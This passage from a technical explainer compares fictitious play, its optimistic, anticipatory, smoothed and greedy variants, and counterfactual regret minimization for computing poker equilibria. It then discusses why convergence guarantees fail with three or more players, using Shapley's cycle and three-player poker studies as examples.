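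The choice of axes also affects how the results look. On a logarithmic vertical axis, a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 looks as large as one from 0.1 to 0.2, so small late fluctuations that may be invisible on an ordinary axis stand out. A logarithmic horizontal axis compresses the later rounds. If it runs from round 1 to round 10,000, the second half of the run takes up only 7.5% of the width. When both axes are logarithmic, a gap proportional to 1/√t appears as a straight line with a slope of −1/2. A straight stretch doesn't prove that this rate will last, because the slow games described earlier can take enormous numbers of rounds to reach their final rates.

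Infrequent measurements can hide oscillations. In the earlier run of rock-paper-scissors where players stay with their current action in a tie, the gap jumps 33 times between rounds 10,000 and 20,000, but measuring every 10,000 rounds would show only a smooth fall. Best-response dynamics in Kuhn poker has a four-round cycle. Since 10,000 is a multiple of four, every measurement would fall at the same point in the cycle, and the last iterate would appear to have a constant gap of 1/3.

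A single run may also be unrepresentative. Fictitious play is deterministic once you fix the starting strategies and the tie-breaking rule, but both can greatly affect the results, as the tie-breaking rule did in the earlier runs of rock-paper-scissors. Averaging over many runs can produce a smooth curve even when every run oscillates, if the runs peak at different times. Plotting some individual runs, or the range across runs, avoids this.

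Finally, the amount of work in a round differs greatly between methods. With 10,000 oracle calls, fictitious play completes 10,000 rounds, while a method that makes five calls per round completes 2,000. Counting oracle calls doesn't fully measure computation either, because an exact best response takes much longer to compute in a larger game. In Heinrich and colleagues' tests, measuring time in seconds revealed the sampled method's advantage with 60 cards.

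In simultaneous fictitious play with uniform averaging, the players' next best responses already give the duality gap, but with linear or quadratic averaging, each measurement needs two extra best responses. Restarts require the gap in every round, so a fair comparison has to count those extra best responses too.

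## Which changes to the algorithms reduce the oscillation?

The duality gap in fictitious play rises when a player commits a whole round to one strategy and another becomes better before the round ends. Several modifications are meant to reduce this overshoot by changing the weights of past rounds, forecasting the opponent's next move, smoothing the choice between nearly equal strategies, or adjusting the step size. Counterfactual regret minimization, the usual method for poker, replaces the best response altogether.

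### Giving later rounds more weight

Suppose round t has weight wₜ, and Wₜ is the total weight through round t. The average strategy then moves a fraction wₜ₊₁/Wₜ₊₁ of the way towards the newest best response. Equal weights give the usual step of 1/(t+1), and weights proportional to the round number give 2/(t+2). Early strategies are usually the worst, and linear weights shrink their share of the average faster than equal weights do.

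A program can use the weights only to compute the average strategies it outputs, as in the 2023 comparison on Kuhn and Leduc poker, or it can also have the players respond to the weighted averages. If the players respond to linearly weighted averages, the updates use the standard step size of the *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, a 1956 method that minimises a smooth function by repeatedly moving towards the point that minimises a linear approximation of it. Markakis and Santorinaios point out that ordinary fictitious play is the same algorithm with a step size of 1/(t+1).

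In continuous time, responding to weighted averages would make the gap fall as 1/W, which is 1/t² for linear weights. In rounds, the earlier equation for the cumulative gap becomes

Wₜ₊₁ · Gap after round t+1 = Wₜ · Gap after round t + g₁ + g₂,

where g₁ and g₂ now measure overtaking in weighted totals. The newest round has weight t+1, so an overshoot in that round also counts t+1 times. Old errors fade faster but new ones are larger, and Robinson's theorem does not cover this version. Linear weights are safer with a method that keeps the weighted regrets small, since the weighted regrets then bound the gap of the weighted average.

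### Anticipating the opponent's next reply

*Optimistic fictitious play* assumes that the opponent will repeat the latest strategy, so it counts that strategy twice:

xₜ₊₁ = best response to y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ + yₜ.

*Anticipatory fictitious play*, which Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, introduced, calculates a forecast instead:

1. Each player finds the reply that ordinary fictitious play would make, x′ = BR₁(Yₜ) or y′ = BR₂(Xₜ).
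2. Each player adds the opponent's predicted reply to the opponent's average, with weight 1/(t+1).
3. Each player plays a best response to this extended average. Only these second replies enter the averages that the procedure returns.

A correct forecast prevents the cumulative gap from rising. Suppose the players choose row i and column j, and both turn out to be best responses at the end of the round. The new cumulative gap is then the difference between the totals of row i and column j. The round added Aᵢⱼ to both totals, so this difference is the same as it was before the round, and it cannot exceed the old cumulative gap. It is smaller than the old gap if i or j was not yet a best response when the round began. The cumulative gap can still rise when a forecast is wrong, which happens mostly around a switch.

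In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, players keep their current action in a tie. Both methods soon settle into runs of three rounds and a duality gap of 2/t. Ordinary fictitious play does the same when the players switch at every tie.

The same comparison is possible in Kuhn poker. Take the simultaneous version and start with the strategies from the first round of the four-round cycle described earlier. If the players break ties in favour of the plans they already use, each player only ever needs the two plans from that cycle. The gaps of the average strategies, in chips, are:

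| Rounds | Fictitious play | Optimistic | Anticipatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.133 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.060 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.047 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

From round 35 on, optimistic fictitious play repeats a six-round pattern, and its duality gap after t rounds is exactly 1/(3t). The anticipatory version reaches this pattern in round 2, but it needs two oracle calls per player per round. After 100 calls per player, it has completed 50 rounds and its gap is twice that of the optimistic version.

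Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that optimistic fictitious play, with any tie-breaking rule, has bounded total regret in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium has each player mixing both plans. The duality gap is therefore of order 1/t. The regret bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest payoff and the smallest difference between two payoffs. The result covers the run above, where each player uses two plans, but not Kuhn poker in general.

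For larger games the evidence is experimental. Lazarsfeld and colleagues ran 10,000 rounds from 100 random starts on each kind of game. With 50 actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 1, the total regret averaged 177 for ordinary fictitious play and 13 for the optimistic version, or gaps of 0.018 and 0.0013. With 15 actions, the optimistic version's regret averaged 4.3, so its regret seems to grow with the size of the game even if it stays bounded over time. On poker, the optimistic version did better than ordinary fictitious play in the 2023 comparison.

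Cloud and colleagues proved that anticipatory fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game, with the same extremely slow general bound as Robinson's. The theorem applies to poker if the program averages strategies by realization weight, as XFP does. They proved a rate of 1/t only for special games, including those with three or four actions arranged in a circle, where each action beats one neighbour and loses to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the highest score never exceeds 2, whatever the tie-breaking rule.

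Cloud and colleagues also compared ordinary and anticipatory fictitious play on 1,000 random games with 30 actions per player, allowing both methods the same number of best responses. Ordinary fictitious play was often ahead at the start, but after about 130 best responses the anticipatory version was better in essentially every game. With neural networks, the anticipatory version improved the estimated worst-case payoff in a simple fighting game from −10.6 to −7.4, where the maximum is 20, but made no difference in a second video game. They did not test either method on poker.

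### Adding noise to the reply

A best response can change completely when two totals differ by a tiny amount. *Stochastic fictitious play* softens this by adding a random number to each plan's total payoff before choosing the highest. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution of scale β, a plan with total payoff Uᵢ is chosen with probability

e^(Uᵢ/β) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ/β).

Plans that are nearly tied therefore get similar probabilities, and the player moves gradually from one to the other.

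Dziwoki and Horčík (2026), in *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games*, use the fact that this is also the rule of a standard online-learning method with low regret against any opponent. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and neither player has more than n plans, then with a suitable β the averages reach a gap of ε within

((2 + √(2 ln n)) / ε)²

rounds with probability at least one half. If a run fails, the program starts again, so it needs two runs on average at most. The number of plans enters only through its logarithm. With 10⁴³ plans and payoffs that range over 26 chips, as in Leduc poker, a gap of 0.1 chips takes about 17 million rounds.

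Every plan needs its own random number, and no program can draw 10⁴³ of them. Methods that rely on an ordinary best-response oracle can also take too many rounds. Dziwoki and Horčík cite a 2016 theorem by Hazan and Koren that any such method needs on the order of √n rounds for some payoff tables, ignoring logarithmic factors. Dziwoki and Horčík suggest adding noise to the payoffs at the endings of a game tree and then calling the ordinary oracle once. This sped up a related algorithm on games outside poker, but their own theorem does not cover it.

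Their experiments also show that noise helps only in some games. On random payoff tables, noise did not speed up fictitious play, and the anticipatory version without noise was the fastest method. In Morra, a game in which players show some fingers and guess the total, the noisy versions were far faster. Even with many fingers, the noisy versions solved the game quickly, while both ordinary and anticipatory fictitious play did poorly.

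*Follow the perturbed leader* needs less computation because it adds noise to the list of total losses that the oracle receives. In poker, this list has one entry for each action at each information set, which is fewer than 450 per player in Leduc. As Chakrabarti and colleagues summarise, the duality gap of its average strategies falls as 1/√N after N oracle calls. In an optimistic version, the gap falls as 1/T after T rounds, but the number of calls per round grows with T, so the gap still falls as 1/√N in the total number of calls.

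### Smoothing the reply without randomness

Instead of drawing one plan at random, a player can move towards the whole smoothed best response described earlier, here written σ. Faizal and colleagues study the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + β [σ(Ayₖ) − xₖ],

with the corresponding rule for the second player. Here β is the step size, and a higher temperature τ means more smoothing. Their guarantee is for the current strategies, but these already blend many past replies, much like the average in fictitious play. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and at most n plans per player, the gap after K rounds is at most

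(1 − β)ᴷ V₁ + 2n²β/τ + 2τ ln n,

where V₁ depends on the starting strategies. The first term is the remaining effect of the start, which shrinks by the same factor as the gap in ordinary fictitious play while the replies stay best. The second comes from overshooting and the third from using a smoothed response instead of an exact one.

The proof tracks V, a smoothed version of the gap in which the payoff of each player's reply is increased by τ times the reply's entropy. V is never below the true gap. Its slope changes gradually, so a step of size β overshoots by an amount of order β². With exact best responses, a step that passes a tie can overshoot by an amount of order β, as large as the progress it makes. More smoothing reduces the overshoot but makes the replies less accurate, so τ and β must both be small, and the method needs on the order of n³/ε² rounds.

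Faizal and colleagues also prove a bound for steps of 2/k in round k, which weight each reply roughly in proportion to its round number. But the factor n³ makes these guarantees impractical for poker if n is the number of complete plans. For Kuhn poker, with 64 plans and a fixed step, more than 10¹¹ rounds are needed to guarantee a gap of 0.01 chips. The corresponding bound for stochastic fictitious play is about 4 million rounds.

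### Choosing the step that minimises the gap

Since a short enough step towards two unique best responses always lowers the gap, Markakis and Santorinaios let the program choose the length of the step. Let z be the current pair of strategies and b the pair of best responses. Their *Almost Greedy Fictitious Play* uses

new z = (1 − η)z + ηb, with η between δ and 1 chosen to make the gap as small as possible.

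The minimum step δ is a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻⁸. The fully greedy version sets δ = 0 and can get stuck at a tie.

Suppose both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors. The best response is paper, and the greedy step is 2/3, which gives a mix of one third rock and two thirds paper with a gap of 2/3. Paper and scissors are now tied. If the tie-breaking rule chooses paper again, any positive step makes scissors better and raises the gap, so the greedy step is 0 in this and every later round. If the rule chooses scissors instead, a step of 1/2 halves the gap. Further steps of 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each towards the newly tied action, give a gap of 2/(3k) after k steps in total.

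Greedy steps can get stuck just as quickly in Kuhn poker. In the first round of the four-round cycle, a greedy step of 1/3 leaves the second player bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen a third of the time, as at equilibrium. The first player is then indifferent between the old plan and the one that would bring the pair closer to equilibrium. If the first player keeps the old plan, any further step would raise the gap, so the gap stays at 4/9 of a chip.

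Markakis and Santorinaios noticed the problem because their program did not get stuck. Rounding errors had made its steps a few billionths too long, which was enough to break the ties between plans. The minimum step δ is a deliberate way to break them. It may raise the gap slightly, but it lets the algorithm find a useful direction in the next round.

They state that the gap falls as 1/(κT) until it levels off at roughly √(δ/κ). The number κ depends on the game and compares the payoff difference between the best plans and the next best with the current gap. If that difference is small, a short step is enough to produce a new tie, so the greedy step must be short.

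The proof's use of κ weakens the theorem. Markakis and Santorinaios define κ as the largest value of the ratio over all non-equilibrium strategies, but their proof uses it as a lower bound, which requires the smallest. Just before a tie, the payoff difference can be arbitrarily close to zero while the gap is still large, so if such ties exist, the smallest value over all strategies is zero. The proof would need a positive lower bound on the ratio for the strategies that a run visits. Markakis and Santorinaios say that they could not bound κ, but argue that it does not vanish near equilibrium in typical games.

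The experiments are more encouraging. On a random game with 50 actions per player, the method reached a gap of 10⁻⁴ in just over 4 seconds, while ordinary fictitious play took about 195 seconds. The gap fell roughly as n/T for n actions. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the gap in rock-paper-scissors levelled off just below 0.01, which is consistent with the theorem.

Markakis and Santorinaios tested only games written as payoff tables. In a game tree, each trial value of the step size η would need a new best response for each player. Finding the best η to within 10⁻⁸ by repeated halving takes about 27 trials, so a round would take far more computation than a round of ordinary fictitious play.

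### Small steps built from several best responses

Chakrabarti and colleagues' optimistic away-step method limits how far the strategy moves in each round. If ℓₜ lists the losses of the player's actions in round t, the next strategy is approximately

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises ⟨2ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁, x⟩ + ‖x − xₜ‖² / (2η).

This is mirror descent with the straight-line distance, except that it forecasts the next losses by continuing the latest change.

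The formula asks for a mixed strategy, but the oracle returns only pure ones. The program solves it approximately with *away-step Frank-Wolfe*, storing the current strategy as a weighted collection of plans:

1. It asks the oracle which plan would lower the objective fastest if it received more weight.
2. It finds the plan in the collection that would lower the objective fastest if it lost weight.
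3. It makes whichever of these two changes promises the faster improvement, with a step length based on the slope. Taking weight away can remove a plan entirely.
4. It repeats these steps until the possible improvement is below a set tolerance.

Ordinary Frank-Wolfe steps can only dilute a bad plan by adding others, which is slow when the best strategy does not use that plan at all. With away steps, the error shrinks by a constant factor per call on average, so reaching a tolerance of 1/t² in round t takes only about log t calls. The number of calls also depends on the shape of the strategy set. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that, apart from the set's size, the relevant factor grows at most in proportion to the number of a player's actions across all information sets, not the number of complete plans.

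To see why the small steps help, consider their bound on each player's regret:

regret ≤ C/η + η Σ‖ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁‖² − (1/(4η)) Σ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖².

A player's losses change only because the opponent moves. When the two players' regret bounds are added, each player's negative term offsets the other's positive term, provided η is small enough. The total regret therefore stays below a constant, and the duality gap of the average strategies falls as 1/T, or as log N/N after N oracle calls. The total regret equals T times this gap, so it cannot be negative. The sum of squared movements must therefore be finite, and the strategies must move less and less. From this, Chakrabarti and colleagues show that the best iterate has a gap of order 1/√T, with no hard-to-compute constant in the bound.

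They also prove that the last iterate approaches equilibrium, apart from an error caused by the tolerance. With a fixed tolerance ε, the squared distance from the set of equilibria is at most

2(1 + c/4)⁻ᵗ × the initial squared distance + about 50ε/c,

where c is the smaller of 1/2 and η²ν²/25. The constant ν describes how quickly players' incentives to deviate grow as they move away from equilibrium, and it is usually hard to calculate. With η = 1/4 and ν = 1, the first term halves about every 1,100 rounds. If ν is 0.01, it takes about 11 million. The remaining error can be made small cheaply, because the number of oracle calls grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

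In their poker experiments, Chakrabarti and colleagues generally got better results by fixing the number of oracle calls per round than by requiring a given accuracy. They also started each round with the collection of plans from the previous one. These settings differ from those in the theorems, so the proof of convergence does not directly cover the fastest runs.

### Counterfactual regret minimization

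Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) needs no best-response oracle. For each action at each information set, it stores the accumulated regret and the accumulated realization weight, and it computes the average strategy from the realization weights. In Leduc poker this is fewer than 900 numbers per player. Each update takes one pass through the game tree, much like computing a best response.

*Regret matching* chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets. Fictitious play puts all the probability on the leading plan, while regret matching shifts it gradually as one regret overtakes another.

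The geometry of this rule keeps the regrets small. Let R be the list of positive regrets at an information set and g the list of regrets that the latest round adds. Each entry of g is an action's payoff minus the average payoff of the current strategy x, so the entries, weighted by x, sum to zero. Since x is proportional to R, g is perpendicular to R. By Pythagoras, adding g increases the squared length of R by at most the squared length of g. After T rounds, the length of R is therefore at most √T times the largest possible length of g.

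Zinkevich and colleagues, who introduced CFR in 2007, proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the information sets. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) notes that the whole-game regret therefore grows no faster than √T, although convergence in practice is often faster. Dividing by T shows that the gap of the average strategies falls at least as fast as 1/√T. The constant depends on the number of information sets and actions, so the 10⁴³ plans in Leduc poker do not slow the guaranteed convergence as they do for fictitious play.

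*A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* describes CFR as roughly a smoothed form of fictitious play, because the accumulated regrets reflect the opponent's average play and the next strategy is a smoothed response to it. The connection is clearest when each information set uses probabilities proportional to e^(η × regret) instead of regret matching. The paper also shows how to compute a smoothed response in one pass through the tree by replacing the maximum at each information set with this smoother choice, which avoids drawing noise for every complete plan.

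*CFR+* changes ordinary CFR by resetting negative regrets to zero after every round, updating the players in turn, and weighting round t by t in the average. Without the reset, an action that has done badly for a long time builds up a large negative regret, and the player doesn't try it again until later gains cancel that regret. With the reset, the player can return to the action as soon as it starts to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the duality gap of CFR+ falls at about 1/T in practice. The proved worst-case rate is 1/√T for both CFR+ and ordinary CFR. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ in 2015 to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em.

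### Does the last iterate of CFR converge?

The regret argument covers only the average strategy. *A Unified View* observes that CFR's current strategy often plays well in practice, although no bound explains this. According to *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (Sullins and Kash, 2026), Cai and colleagues later found games in which the current strategies of several methods based on CFR+'s update do not converge. Variants with smoothing or an extra forecasting step do converge in games written as payoff tables. Other researchers have proved last-iterate convergence for poker-like games by adding regularization or using optimistic methods on the whole game tree.

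Forecasting alone does not solve the problem. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) examines predictive regret matching+, which forecasts the next regrets before choosing a strategy. It is the fastest method on most benchmark games, but not on those based on poker. In one game with three actions per player, the duality gap of its average strategies falls only at a rate of about 1/√T.

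Zhang and colleagues trace the slow rate to the magnitude of the regret vector. When the magnitude is large, a new regret of a given size hardly changes the proportions between the entries, so the strategy changes little. In predictive regret matching+, the magnitude can shrink, and the strategy then changes more at each update. This makes the strategy unstable and harder for the opponent to forecast.

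Their new family of methods, IR-PRM+, prevents the list from shrinking. At each information set, a player does the following:

1. Add the forecast payoffs to the stored regrets, then subtract the same number from every entry and set negative entries to zero. Choose that number so that the list keeps its length.
2. Play each action with a probability proportional to its entry.
3. Correct the list for the error in the forecast and again set negative entries to zero. This step can lengthen the list but never shortens it.

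In Zhang and colleagues' version, the players calculate provisional strategies, evaluate the game with them to get the forecasts, and then evaluate it again with the final strategies. They proved that the duality gap of the average strategies falls as 1/T and that the gap of the best iterate falls as 1/√T. In October 2026, Sullins and Kash proved the same rates for a version that uses the previous round's payoffs as the forecast and so needs half as many evaluations. Their result covers simultaneous and alternating updates.

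Sullins and Kash also show that the gap of the current strategies tends to zero and that these strategies approach the set of equilibria. The key step is to prove that the regret lists cannot grow forever. Forecast errors make each list grow, but as the two players' lists get longer, their strategies move less after an update and this effect shrinks. The theorem gives no rate for the last iterate, and the constants in the other rates depend on the game.

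The version for game trees needs a condition that Sullins and Kash call full reach, which ensures that every information set has positive weight when the proof combines their regrets. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as applying to games with fully mixed equilibria, which give every action a positive probability. Kuhn poker has no such equilibrium, because no equilibrium strategy calls with the jack. If the result only requires that a player's own equilibrium choices can lead to every information set, Kuhn poker qualifies, because every first-player equilibrium with a below 1/3 sometimes checks each card. Even this weaker condition can fail in larger poker games, because good players may avoid some lines of play entirely.

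### Cost and guarantees

The table lists the proved rates for the duality gap after t rounds. For the two methods marked with an asterisk, the current strategy is a blend of past replies, so the guarantee is listed under "last iterate". "None" means the theorems discussed here give no guarantee.

| Method | Work per player per round | Average iterate | Last iterate | What the guarantee depends on |
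|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | 1 best response | tends to 0, with no common power of t | none | payoffs and number of plans |
| Anticipatory | 2 best responses | tends to 0, 1/t in special games | none | payoffs and number of plans |
| Optimistic | 1 best response | 1/t in two-by-two games with a mixed equilibrium | none | differences between payoffs |
| Stochastic | 1 best response with noise on every plan | √(log n / t), with probability at least 1/2 | none | payoff range and log of the number of plans n |
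| Perturbed leader | 1 best response with noise | 1/√t | none | size of the strategy set |
| Smoothed response* | 1 smoothed response | – | about 1/√t, with smoothing set for the target | number of plans |
| Almost greedy* | 1 best response and a search for the step | – | 1/(κt) down to a floor, if κ has a positive lower bound | κ, which has no known bound |
| Optimistic away-step | about log t best responses | 1/t | exponential fall to a floor | number of actions, and ν for the last iterate |
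| CFR and CFR+ | 1 pass through the tree | 1/√t | none | number of information sets and actions |
| IR-PRM+ in CFR, previous-round forecast | 1 pass through the tree | 1/t | tends to 0, with no rate | full reach and a game constant |

For a program that only needs an average strategy for poker, CFR+ has a usable general bound and takes about as much computation per round as fictitious play. If only a best-response oracle is available, the optimistic away-step method has the strongest guarantees in the table, and it also did best in the 2023 tests on Kuhn and Leduc poker. Optimistic fictitious play is much simpler to implement, but its fast rate in poker is proved only for special runs like the one above.

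## What happens with three or more players?

The convergence theorems for fictitious play require one player's gain to be the other's loss. Three-player poker is still zero-sum, but two players can both gain at the third's expense, so these theorems don't apply. Fictitious play can then cycle forever without the players' average strategies approaching an equilibrium. It has converged in some three-player games, although no theorem guaranteed that it would.

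### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley published the standard counterexample in 1964. It is a game for two players that is not zero-sum. In this version, which Ganzfried simulated, the first number in each square is the first player's payoff and the second number is the second player's:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Row 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
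| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

The first player does best by matching the second player's number. The second player does best by choosing the number just before the first player's, counting 3 as the number before 1. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses each number a third of the time and earns an average of 1 per round.

Suppose they start at row 1 and column 1, move simultaneously, and keep their current choice in a tie. The last column gives the gap of their average strategies:

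| Rounds | First player | Second player | Length of run | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | row 1 | column 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | row 1 | column 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5–13 | row 3 | column 3 | 9 | 0.39 |
| 14–37 | row 3 | column 2 | 24 | 0.39 |
| 38–100 | row 2 | column 2 | 63 | 0.39 |
| 101–262 | row 2 | column 1 | 162 | 0.39 |
| 263–676 | row 1 | column 1 | 414 | 0.39 |

Before round 263, column 3 trails column 1 by 413 points in total payoff. It gains one point per round, so it needs 414 rounds to get ahead. From the fifth run on, each run's length is twice the previous run's length, plus the lengths of the two runs before that, plus 3. The ratio between the lengths of successive runs therefore approaches 2.55.

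In rock-paper-scissors, each run was only three rounds longer than the last, so a single run made up a shrinking share of the history. In Shapley's game, the latest run always ends up as about 61% of all the rounds played, which is enough to pull the average away from equilibrium again. The gap keeps cycling forever, rising to about 0.49 during each long run before returning to 0.39.

Ganzfried's simulation of a million rounds has the same pattern. The totals for the first player's three choices were about 9,200, 59,800 and 387,000 when the player switched away from each. Each choice lasts for two runs, so each total should be about 2.55² ≈ 6.5 times the previous one, and the simulated totals match this. Shapley's argument also covers other tie-breaking rules, alternating moves and continuous time. Monderer and Sela later gave a simpler proof based on general rules for how players can switch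 in fictitious play.

This becomes a zero-sum game if we add a third player who has no choices and pays whatever the other two win. Buck and colleagues use this construction to show that Robinson's theorem does not extend to three players. The third player loses 3 in every round of the cycle, compared with an average of 2 at equilibrium.

Ganzfried also tried 100,000 random starting strategies in the two-player version. After 100,000 rounds, 33,403 of the runs were within 0.0001 of equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain more than that by changing strategy. In these runs, the players' first replies land on a square that pays both players nothing, which happens a third of the time. The players then cycle through the three zero-payoff squares forever. They use each number equally often, so their average strategies converge to the equilibrium, but they earn nothing in any round.

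Ganzfried suspects that other games in Shapley's family behave similarly. However, *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1998) proves that, in general, fictitious play cannot converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium in which both players use more than two pure strategies. The successful starts may therefore depend on the exact symmetry of these payoffs. In Foster and Young's larger coordination game, which has eight choices per player, only 182 of 100,000 starts came equally close to an equilibrium.

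### The gap for several players

With n players, the gap is still the sum of what each could gain by deviating alone:

Gap(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ [max_z uᵢ(z, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ)].

Here x₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i. The gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the actual payoffs add up to zero, so only the best-response payoffs remain.

In continuous time, each player's average xᵢ moves towards the current best reply bᵢ at a rate of (bᵢ − xᵢ)/t. With two players, the gap then changes according to

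t · dGap/dt = u₁(b₁, b₂) + u₂(b₁, b₂) − Gap.

The two payoffs on the right cancel in a zero-sum game, which gives the 1/t rate.

With three players, the first player's best-response payoff changes for two reasons, because both opponents' averages are moving. The second player's movement contributes u₁(b₁, b₂, x₃) − u₁(b₁, x₂, x₃), divided by t, and the third player's contributes a similar term. Adding up all six contributions gives

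t · dGap/dt = L − 2 · Gap,

where L = −[u₁(x₁, b₂, b₃) + u₂(b₁, x₂, b₃) + u₃(b₁, b₂, x₃)].

L is the total that the three players would lose if each in turn kept to their average strategy while the other two switched to their latest replies. L need not be zero or even small. If L is larger than twice the gap, the gap rises. Buck and colleagues tried to extend the two-player proof and concluded that there is no cancellation in general.

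If the averages converge, their limit is still an equilibrium, even with three or more players. Any action that keeps a positive share of the average must keep being chosen, so it must be a best response to strategies arbitrarily close to the limit, and therefore to the limit itself. A program can also still compute the gap to check any strategies that fictitious play produces.

### Low regret is no longer enough

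In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret for both players guarantees a small gap for their average strategies. Shapley's cycle shows that this guarantee can fail in other games. After 676 rounds, the first player has won 1,163 points, and the best fixed row would have won 1,166. The second player has won 865, and the best fixed column would have won 869. The average regrets add up to 7/676, or about 0.01, but the gap is 0.39.

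The total regret rises by one point per run, and the runs keep getting longer, so the average regret tends to zero. The gap does not, because it is calculated as if the players chose independently from their average strategies. In the actual cycle, they never land on a square worth no points. If they drew independently from their average strategies after 676 rounds, they would land on one about 13% of the time and lose the 3 points that they share on any other square.

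If all players have low average regret, the record of their joint play is close to a weaker kind of solution called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of plans, one for each player. If a mediator draws a combination from it and each player follows their part, no player could earn more on average by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed plan in advance. However, the record of joint play may contain coordination that disappears when each player's strategy is averaged separately.

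The same problem arises with three poker players, even though the game is zero-sum. A player's payoff depends on what both opponents do in the same hand, and averaging each opponent's strategies separately loses track of which ones were played together. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which keeps every player's regret low, therefore has no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium with three players. Ganzfried cites a proof that CFR does eliminate strictly dominated actions (those always worse than some alternative), including actions that become dominated once others are gone, but this rules out very little in most realistic poker games.

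### Games where fictitious play converged

Buck and colleagues tested fictitious play on three-player Guts. In their continuous version of the game, each player receives a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. All players decide at the same time whether to hold or drop. A player who holds alone wins the pot. If several hold, the best hand wins, and each of the others who held must match the pot for the next round. A strategy is a threshold above which the player holds.

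The only symmetric equilibrium has a threshold of 1/√2, or about 0.71. For a player whose hand is exactly at the common threshold p, holding instead of dropping gains 2 antes if both opponents drop and loses 2 if either holds. The player is indifferent when the probability that both opponents drop, p², is 1/2.

In a version with 501 possible thresholds, fictitious play converged to this one. The gap after n rounds shrank roughly as 1/n, the same rate as in continuous time with two players. The players' latest best responses also converged, which cannot happen in two-player Kuhn poker. Guts has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the players can settle on it without randomising to keep anyone indifferent. Buck and colleagues conjecture that fictitious play converges in Guts for any number of players, but have no proof.

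They also studied small symmetric games in which the players end up with unequal payoffs. In the "Jacob game", each of three players chooses 1 or 2. If exactly two players match, each of them pays the third player the number they chose. In one equilibrium, every player chooses 1 with probability 2/3 and breaks even on average. But fictitious play converged to an equilibrium in which one player chooses 2 and wins 2 chips per round, while the other two choose 1 and lose one chip each.

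In a second Jacob game, with three choices, fictitious play always converged to an equilibrium in which two players win 1 each and the third loses 2. The players have identical roles, so only the starting strategies and random tie-breaking can decide who loses. In an enlarged version, the two winners could raise their average winnings to 1.5 each by switching together between two pairs of choices, but fictitious play settled on one pair and left them with 1 each.

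Ganzfried and Sandholm (2008) had a much larger success earlier, in *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold’em Tournaments*. They studied the end of a tournament, with three players remaining, 13,500 chips between them, and prizes of $50, $30 and $20. The forced bets were so large that the players were limited to betting everything or folding.

The value of winning a hand depends on how the tournament continues from there, so the algorithm had two loops:

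1. It started with estimated prize winnings for each player at each of the 946 possible divisions of the chips.
2. For each division, it ran fictitious play on a single hand, using those estimates as payoffs, until no player could gain more than a small amount by deviating.
3. It replaced the estimates with the average winnings from the new strategies and returned to step 2, until the estimates stopped changing much.

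Fictitious play usually took several hundred rounds per division to bring the possible gain in a hand below $0.001. The outer loop took 21 passes of several hours each.

This does not prove that the strategies form an equilibrium of the whole tournament, because the estimated values and the strategies could be consistent and still be wrong. In follow-up work, Ganzfried and Sandholm checked the result by calculating how much a player could gain by deviating over the rest of the tournament. The most anyone could gain, from any starting division of chips, was $0.0488, or about 0.05% of the prize money. The check applies to the game in which players can only go all-in or fold.

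As in Guts, the strategies involved very little randomisation. With equal chips, the player in the big blind never randomised noticeably when facing two all-in bets, except with a few hands for which fictitious play had not quite settled. These successes are therefore weaker evidence about how fictitious play behaves in games like Kuhn poker, where randomising is essential.

### Billingham's models of repeated Kuhn poker

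Three-player Kuhn poker uses four cards: ace, king, queen and jack. Each player receives one card, and a bet is one chip. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) studies a version in which only the third player may bet and further restrictions leave each player one decision. The third player decides how often to bluff with the jack, the first how often to call with the king, and the second how often to call with the queen. When the pot P is above about 6.77 chips, this small game has three separate equilibria.

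Billingham models players who gradually adjust their frequencies. Each frequency f changes at the rate

df/dt = k f(1 − f) × ∂E/∂f,

where E is the player's average profit per hand and k sets the speed. The derivative is positive if raising f would increase the player's profit at the opponents' current frequencies, and the factor f(1 − f) keeps f between 0 and 1. For example, if the third player bluffs with a fraction b of jacks, the first player's calling frequency c follows

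dc/dt = k c(1 − c)(b − 2/P).

The first player calls more often while b is above 2/P and less often while it is below.

In fictitious play, the first player would compare 2/P with the average of b over all past rounds, then switch completely to calling or folding. Billingham's players instead react to the current frequencies, and they move faster when there is more to gain. Their adjustments also do not shrink over time.

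In this model, the bluffing and calling frequencies rise and fall in a cycle. Either the first or the second player ends up catching the bluffs, and when there are three equilibria, the starting frequencies determine which player does.

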